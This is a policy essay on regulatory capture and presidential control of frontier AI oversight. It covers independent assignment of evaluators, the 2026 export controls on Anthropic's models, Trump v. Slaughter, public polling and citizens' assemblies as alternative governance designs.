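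The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a study commission created by Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of that year's top-rated mortgage securities.

Bad forecasting explains part of this. The agencies underestimated the risk that house prices would fall across the country at once, and an honest agency could have made the same mistake. But who paid the agencies seems to have mattered too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. Both rated the same companies, and their ratings differed more where the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake. AI evaluators could have both problems, with immature tests and a client they are afraid to lose.

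In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind. The final law mainly ordered a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board. Independent assignment of evaluators will probably be easier to put into a new AI law than to impose later on companies that already choose their own.

The FAA relied on Boeing's own staff to help certify the 737 MAX. The agency has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, because they know the aircraft and it can't afford enough engineers. From 2009, a unit inside Boeing acted on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing selected the unit's members. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45 people.

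According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated to a Boeing unit 28 of the 87 plans for certifying the 737 MAX. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of respondents from the unit reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they complained. Congressional investigators published the survey after the crashes.

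Both Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had a strong reason to avoid attention to the software, because it would have owed Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the FAA had required simulator training for pilots. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training.

The members of that group were the FAA's own staff, so ending delegation alone would not have prevented the deception. Government staff can also be too lenient without being deceived, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was at Davis-Besse. The main lesson for AI is that a regulator can delegate so much that it no longer has the people to notice when a company misleads it. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the members of the company units that do delegated work and prohibited companies from interfering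 with that work.

### A commission whose members had investments

Expert commissions have a different problem, which is that the experts may gain from their own advice. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence from 2019 to 2021. Its members included the chief executive of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business, and senior AI researchers at Microsoft and Google. The commission recommended raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

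In 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and organisations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman, and that he had not publicly disclosed them. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule. That suggests the rules were weak, since the public could not take his investments into account when judging his advice.

At first the commission also met largely in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it in 2019. That December a federal judge, Trevor McFadden, ruled that the commission had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2020, when the commission had been working for more than a year, he ruled that the law on federal advisory committees also applied, which required it to open its meetings and publish its records.

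Those laws cover the executive branch and generally don't apply to the legislative branch, where Congressman Lieu's proposed AI commission would have been. Congress would therefore have to write similar duties into any bill based on his proposal.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this case shows a serious conflict of interest but doesn't prove that the industry changed the commission's advice. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion in total to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the four companies whose staff had sat on the commission. But these were the country's main suppliers and would probably have won the work anyway, and many people with no investments also thought the government should spend more on AI.

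### AI companies and the laws that would govern them

In an early study of capture in American AI policy, published in 2024, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discussed, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and 9 control of information. The experts worried mainly that the industry would get weak rules, lopsided rules or none at all. Carpenter calls this corrosive capture, to distinguish it from the kind that keeps out competitors. Interviews can only record what informed people suspect, and the study predates the present bills.

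AI companies' political spending has grown quickly. OpenAI spent about $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million, according to disclosures published in January 2026. Spending on elections is far larger. Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million. The group prefers a single national framework to separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored his state's frontier AI law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports stronger rules.

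Politicians hear from AI companies on both sides of the debate, which makes it harder for any one company to control the outcome. But large developers share some interests, such as rules they can afford to follow and limits on officials' power to stop a model.

AI companies have also helped to write the proposals. Demis Hassabis designed a standards body that would test his own company's models, and Anthropic drafted a bill under which the government would need a judge's approval to stop a model. The companies' intent and action are easy to show, but it is much harder to show that these proposals go against the public interest, since there are honest reasons for wanting a judge involved. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to help design a new body, but alongside research institutions and civil society groups that have less to gain.

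In a letter published by ARI (2026) on September 16, twenty organisations urged the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to make independent audits compulsory. Although the signatories were lobbying too, and their letter is evidence of distrust rather than capture, an audit is hardly independent if the developer picks the auditor.

### Comparing the remedies

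Congress has good reason to build in protections against capture from the start. *Agency Hygiene* (2010), Nicholas Bagley's reply to Barkow, points out that her proposals leave open what to do about an agency that industry has already captured. Repairing such an agency takes good information and political will, and Bagley thought Congress might take a very long time to act.

Random assignment has the strongest evidence, as long as the fee covers honest work and somebody checks the results. With only a few developers and perhaps a few evaluators, the draw would not be very random, and officials would have to exclude any evaluator with a conflict of interest. But a developer still couldn't dismiss an evaluator for reporting bad news. The government's own testers could repeat one evaluation in five, as the engineers did in Gujarat, if they had enough staff.

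The money would come from a levy that developers pay through the government. It could be based on their revenue or the computing power they used, regardless of what the evaluators found. This is safer than letting each company negotiate a fee, though it doesn't remove all industry influence. The FDA negotiates its fees with drug companies every five years, and the companies can use those negotiations to ask for faster reviews in return.

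Cooling-off periods address the risk that staff will favour a company they hope to work for later. They also make recruitment harder, a serious drawback for the American testing centre, which is trying to attract specialists for short periods. A narrow restriction would harm recruitment less. American law, for example, bars senior bank examiners for a year from working for a bank they recently supervised, but lets them work for others. There are so few frontier developers that even this rule could exclude an AI tester from most of the best jobs, so the government might have to pay people while they waited.

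Public records cost the least and best suit a commission, whose influence depends on people trusting its advice. Members could publish their investments before the first meeting and sell any that the work might affect. The European Union goes further by keeping AI companies' employees off its scientific panel. For an agency, the most useful records would be logs of meetings with developers, the reasons for each decision, and any changes officials made to an evaluator's findings. Some of this would have to stay secret for security reasons, but rarely the names of companies that asked for meetings.

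## Legitimacy and political control: who may stop a model, and who can stop the regulator

Most protections against regulatory capture stop companies from steering officials but do little to stop a president from using a regulator to reward friends or punish critics. This became a practical concern in June 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to take two frontier models off the market without any new law. Export controls are a licensing system for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

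### The licensing system already in force

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports need a licence. Its control list has more than 3,000 entries, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and the bureau also restricts exports to certain customers and for certain uses. A company needs a licence to export even an ordinary, unlisted pump if it knows the customer will use it to make chemical weapons. An engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague is also exporting it under the rules.

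An exporter works out whether it needs a licence and applies to the bureau online. The Defense, State and Energy departments can usually review the application too, and if they disagree, the case goes to committees of increasingly senior officials. A 1995 executive order gives officials 90 days to decide or send the case to the president. A company that loses can appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau, and his decision is final.

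Courts have very little power over these decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require public comment and let judges overturn arbitrary decisions. Esquel, a Hong Kong shirtmaker, sued after the department restricted exports to one of its subsidiaries in 2020 over alleged forced labour. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the restrictions, holding that the company could not use the ordinary grounds for review and would have to show that officials had clearly exceeded their powers.

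A developer could also claim that a restriction violated the Constitution. In 1999 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, persuaded an appeals court that export limits on his encryption code restricted free speech. The court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again, so the question is still open.

Two reasons support this arrangement. Officials may be acting on secret intelligence, and an exporter that cannot sell a machine tool abroad can usually still sell it at home. The second reason is much weaker for an AI model that customers worldwide reach through the same website.

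### How export controls reached AI models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for frontier developers. Under the order's terms, nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

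Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The bureau can send such a letter without first changing its published rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos or Fable, a version with extra safeguards for public use. The company disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check the nationality of every user.

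In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The government said it imposed them because a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards. CNN identified the partner as Amazon, and Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos* (2026).

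The legal basis was also unusual. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick cited a section of the 2018 Act on emerging technologies, and a rule meant to keep exports from foreign military intelligence. Under the Act, several departments are to identify emerging technologies together, with a period for public comment. But the Act also allows interim controls, which the department can impose by telling a company that it needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, later told a House committee that no other departments had reviewed the decision and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). That may be correct in law, but it means a single shipment of chips can get more scrutiny within the government than the withdrawal of two frontier models did.

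On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described the restrictions as part of an ad hoc regulatory regime. Lutnick lifted all the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these models and future ones. Neither side explained what, if anything, had changed in the models.

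On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It warned that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default". Sam Altman wrote that he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it.

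### Whether this was licensing

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. Officials decided what standards a model had to meet, who got early access and when the public could have it. After the export order against Anthropic, no other developer could safely treat a later request as voluntary. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar.

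The centre worries most about what a president could do with such a power in secret. He could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee. He could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family had invested. The centre presents these cases as hypothetical, but points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the department's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk.

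The administration says it used existing national security powers against a specific danger and otherwise relied on cooperation. The disclaimer in the June 2 order supports this account, but Lutnick's words fit it less well. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

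An activity that is prohibited until officials allow it needs a licence, whatever they call it. Giving any foreigner access to Fable was prohibited in this way from June 12 to June 30, so that restriction was licensing in law as well as in effect. The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear, because no published order barred OpenAI from releasing it, although the company had seen a competitor lose its best products two weeks earlier. Outsiders haven't seen the August framework, so they can't tell whether a developer may refuse to take part.

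Export controls are also badly suited to the danger that officials described. They exempt published software, so Lutnick probably could not have used them against a company that had put its model's weights online for anyone to download, even though that model's safeguards would have been much easier to remove than Fable's.

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block models. It wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). In June 2026 officials already had this power, without the requirements to give reasons, meet deadlines and allow appeals that a licensing law would probably include. Opponents of licensing can still cite that month's events as a warning about giving officials such a power.

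### The president's power to dismiss regulators

One way to keep a president from misusing such a power is to give it to people he can't easily dismiss. On June 29, the day before Lutnick lifted the controls, the Supreme Court largely ruled out that option in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

The Court had first dealt with the question fully in 1926. President Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which a statute required. The Court sided with the president. In 1935, after President Roosevelt dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a legal cause, the Court made an exception for the commission in *Humphrey's Executor*, reasoning that its work was more like a court's or a legislature's than the executive's. Congress relied on this decision for decades when it created regulatory commissions.

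The Court later weakened the exception. In 1988 it acknowledged that people would now regard the commission's powers as at least partly executive, and in 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the 1935 decision to other agencies. In March 2025 Trump fired the trade commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts.

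Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the six-justice majority, reasoned that because the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, he must be able to remove anyone who uses that power on his behalf. Roberts treated the trade commission's rulemaking, in-house cases and lawsuits as executive. He also rejected the idea that commissioners protected from removal are above politics. He argued that they are free of the president but often end up depending more on Congress, so voters can't tell whom to blame when an agency uses its power badly.

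In its opinion, the Supreme Court did not rule on the Federal Reserve, on judges of special tribunals such as the Tax Court, or on bodies that only investigate and inform. Justice Thomas declined to join the part containing these exceptions. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court sided with the Federal Reserve by only five votes to four, according to DLA Piper (2026).

An AI commission could not easily claim the Federal Reserve's exception, which rests on a history of independent monetary policy going back to the first national banks. Computing has no such history. The protection of lower officials is also uncertain. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't directly cover civil servants or inferior officers but gives the government new arguments for dismissing them. The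 testers who examine a model would be in one of these groups.

### What the ruling leaves of an independent AI commission

Congress can still create an AI commission with several Senate-confirmed members who serve fixed terms. But a president who dislikes a decision can dismiss the members who made it and need not give a cause. Trump gave none when he dismissed a nuclear commissioner in 2025. If Congress protected the members from dismissal, a court would probably strike down that protection and leave the rest of the agency in place, as the Supreme Court has done before. Congress could therefore end up with a powerful agency under closer presidential control than it intended.

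An expert commission has better prospects. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and he contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, already works this way. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss him. But that independence limits his powers. In 1986, the Court ruled that Congress could not give him the power to order budget cuts, because he answered to Congress.

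Congress could apply the same division to AI. An independent body in the legislative branch would investigate developers and report its findings, and officials answerable to the president would decide whether to stop a model. A president could still ignore a warning or replace the official who acted on it, but couldn't dismiss the people who issued it.

Sunstein's workaround for his own commission is looser. The president would promise to dismiss members only for cause, but the promise would be unenforceable. Breaking it would still hurt the president politically, and Watergate gives some idea of how much. In 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson issued a formal regulation that he would not remove the special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, except for extraordinary improprieties. President Nixon had Cox dismissed that October anyway. A federal judge ruled the dismissal illegal because the regulation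 was still in force. Cox didn't get his job back, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

Putting the promise in a regulation would be somewhat better than making it in a speech, since a president would have to repeal the regulation openly before breaking it. After *Slaughter*, though, a court might refuse to enforce the regulation on a commissioner's behalf. Neither version would bind the next president or stop a president from appointing loyalists when terms expired. The promise would protect the commission least from a president who wanted to interfere.

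### Checks that don't depend on independence

Other checks can limit a regulator even if the president can dismiss its head at any time. The table describes what each check would have done in June 2026.

| Check | Likely effect on the order against Anthropic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria | Lutnick would have had to find a danger that Congress had defined | Definitions go out of date, and officials can stretch vague ones |
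| Published reasons | Rivals and customers would have learned what was wrong and what would fix it | Some details would help attackers |
| Court orders | Anthropic could have asked a judge to suspend the order within days | Judges usually defer to the executive on national security |
| Congressional review | Members could have forced an early vote | A president can veto most attempts to overrule him |
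| Open meetings | None, because no advisory committee took part | Panels can close meetings to discuss secrets |

If Congress created the power to stop a model in an ordinary statute, the Administrative Procedure Act would generally require the agency to give reasons for its decisions and let courts review them. Congress could exempt the agency from the Act, as it did with export controls. Criteria in the statute would make court review more useful, because even a judge who cannot tell whether a model is dangerous can check whether the secretary made the finding the law required and had some evidence for it.

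The timing of court review also matters. Under Anthropic's draft bill, officials would need a judge's approval before they could stop a model. If review comes only afterwards, an order like June's could expire before a court ruled on it, and the company might settle to get its product back. By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases, and outsiders can't tell how freely it did so.

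A new law would also achieve little if the president could go back to export controls. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making its emergency power the only basis for restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk. But a commerce secretary might still use export controls by describing the same danger as an export problem. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a congressional override to apply "regardless of the authority used".

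A congressional override of orders against a model is hard to design. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber of Congress can't cancel an executive decision by itself. Both chambers have to pass a measure and send it to the president, who could veto an attempt to reverse his own order. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. A more effective check would be for every order to expire after a fixed period unless Congress votes to extend it, because inaction would then favour the developer. But a dangerous model could return to the market because the Senate hadn't found time to vote. Orders under the FRONTIER Act also expire, but the secretary can renew them without asking Congress.

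In June, six days after the order, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick that it appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities" and raised important questions for other developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). At a hearing in July, after the controls had ended, Kessler explained that there had been no interagency review. Congress's ordinary oversight powers can put facts on the record, but they rarely change a decision that lasts 18 days.

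Federal open-meeting law generally requires a commission to let the public watch its meetings, whereas an administrator who heads an agency alone can decide in private. The law on federal advisory committees, which a judge applied to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, also requires open meetings but exempts committees made up entirely of federal officials. Both laws allow closed sessions for classified matters, which would probably cover most discussions of a dangerous model.

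### What the polls say

The majority in *Slaughter* traces a regulator's authority to voters, through the president they elected. But voters disagree with President Trump about the pace of AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, with samples of about 1,000 to 2,100 people and margins of error of 2.5 to 3.5 points.

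| Pollster and dates | Question | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Is AI in the United States "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | Should companies stop or slow powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down | Not published | Not published |
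| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | What should companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development"? | 12% stop, 43% slow down | 68% stop or slow down | 41% stop or slow down |
| Fox News, January 23–26 | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |

The wording seems to matter a good deal. In September, Quinnipiac and CBS both asked American adults whether companies should stop or slow down, and 77 per cent said yes in the Quinnipiac poll, compared with 55 per cent in the CBS poll. Quinnipiac's question mentioned safety evaluations, which gave people a reason to say yes, while CBS's question gave no reason. News in the days between the two polls may account for some of the difference. The Fox poll predates the summer's attacks and asks about the use of AI, not its development.

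Quinnipiac's question comes closest to describing a release gate, but nobody asked people who should do the evaluating. Someone who wants companies to slow down might still object to a commerce secretary deciding which ones must. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to regulate AI. It also cites a survey in which people trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits. Democrats and independents had noticeably less faith in the federal government than Republicans did, which Rose thinks is probably because Republicans control Washington.

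That survey is encouraging for an expert commission. It also suggests that trust in a licensing agency could swing with each new president, since *Slaughter* ties the agency more closely to the president. But people may trust "independent experts" partly because the phrase doesn't refer to anyone in particular. Members of a real panel would have known opinions and a record of decisions that some people disliked.

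### Citizens instead of experts

Both designs leave the decision to a few officials or specialists. Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried another way in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The mayor feared a plague, and scientists argued on both sides. The city set up a review board of ordinary residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, the board allowed the work under safeguards much like those the scientists at Asilomar had recommended, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026).

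The city then made the rules law, so they applied to private laboratories that could have ignored the national guidelines. Observer credits the resulting certainty with attracting the biotechnology companies Cambridge is now known for. It probably helped, but Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted many of them anyway. Better evidence for the board is that its amateur members listened to experts who disagreed and reached a workable answer that the city accepted.

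Political theorist Hélène Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a three-stage process for the public to set principles for AI worldwide. First, AI systems would ask hundreds of millions of people online what they want from the technology and what it should never be allowed to do, and would produce draft principles within months. Smaller groups would then debate the draft online. Finally, citizens' assemblies in many countries would feed their conclusions into a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the earlier text. The United Nations would be the natural body to convene it.

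Parts of this have worked on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, and in some areas its answers were less biased than the standard model's. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in online discussions that Meta held on harassment in virtual reality.

Landemore acknowledges several weaknesses. People who use chatbots are not a representative sample of humanity. The models that summarise their views also lean towards certain values, and a comparison of 25 models with an international survey of values found some of them more secular or more individualist than any society. No court could enforce the result, and she expects it to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but face some consequences for violating. Another problem is that the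 first stage would run on the platforms of the companies whose conduct is in question.

Landemore also makes a more strategic argument with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026) compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a situation from game theory in which everyone gains most by cooperating but will cooperate only if they trust the others to. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare, but a hunter who suspects that someone else will chase a hare will chase one too, and the stag escapes. For AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

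Rival laboratories and governments may mainly need reassurance, not force. Evaluators chosen by the companies can't provide it, particularly to a foreign government. All sides might trust an assembly that is independent of companies and states. But ordinary citizens can't tell whether a laboratory in Shanghai is secretly training a larger model, so the assembly would depend on inspectors with access. Governments that didn't trust the inspectors would have little reason to trust the assembly.

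Citizens' assemblies are also unsuited to some tasks. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues that an assembly could set norms about safety and responsibility, but that its members usually lack the specialised knowledge to diagnose a technical failure, and that sharing the necessary details with them could be dangerous. Emergencies often need a faster response than deliberation allows. An assembly therefore couldn't have judged Fable's safeguards in June, but it could have helped decide beforehand how much risk justifies withdrawing a product that millions of people use. That is a question of values, and neither Lutnick nor a panel of engineers has any special authority to answer it.

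Frazier (2026) proposes a more modest plan for the United States in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. A council of 100 randomly chosen citizens would get three months of training and serve for two years. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave, and federal agencies would buy only models trained to follow one of them. He expects few developers to give up such lucrative contracts. The council would influence how models behave, but it couldn't stop a release, and a company could sell a different model to everyone else.

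### People outside the United States

The order against Anthropic treated all foreigners alike, so a hospital in Canada, a close ally, needed the same permission as a military laboratory in China. American voters can punish a president for a bad decision about AI, but people in allied countries who are affected by it cannot.

Britain temporarily lost access to new models in September, which showed its government how much it depended on Washington. Its AI minister responded cautiously, since British testers still needed American cooperation. The European civic movement Eumans was blunter in Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), objecting to terms "set almost entirely by a handful of companies and two governments", those of the United States and China. It praised Dario Amodei for calling for a slower pace, but noted that his plan lets democratic countries slow down only as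 far as America's lead over China allows.

Neither an American licensing agency nor a commission would fully answer this objection. Nguyen and colleagues suggested reserving seats for allied governments on a new standards body, which would give allies information and a voice. Allies probably wouldn't get a veto, because Congress would be very unlikely to let a foreign official block an American company's product. A commission could offer allies more than an agency could, since the United States would give up less power by letting them help write advice than by letting them help make decisions. An allied government that trusted the advice could use its own law to restrict a model at home.

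### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 six companies signed the White House's voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The accord relies on neither an agency nor independent experts. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The Peruvian newspaper Gestión described it as letting the industry regulate itself in practice.

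On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI, to coordinate federal work on the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members Gestión names are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said they would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and technology companies.

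The Force has some practical advantages over an independent commission. Its members already run large organisations, so they can act on what they learn without waiting for Congress. Clayton can see classified intelligence, and Kupor could make it easier to hire testers. If the Force fails, voters will know that the president was responsible, which is the kind of accountability Roberts had in mind.

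Its members were not chosen for their knowledge of frontier models, though, and none of them is independent. Until 2025 the chairman of the trade commission could at least claim legal protection from the president, but Ferguson, as chairman, now sits on a panel that answers to the president's chief of staff. The Force's stated job is also both to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect the public, and combining promotion with regulation worked badly at the Atomic Energy Commission.

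A commission of outside experts advising the White House would normally have to meet in public and publish its advice, except where secrecy was necessary. A panel made up entirely of officials doesn't have to do either. If Clayton's group warned that a favoured company's model was dangerous, Trump could reject the advice and replace the adviser, and the public might never learn of the warning.
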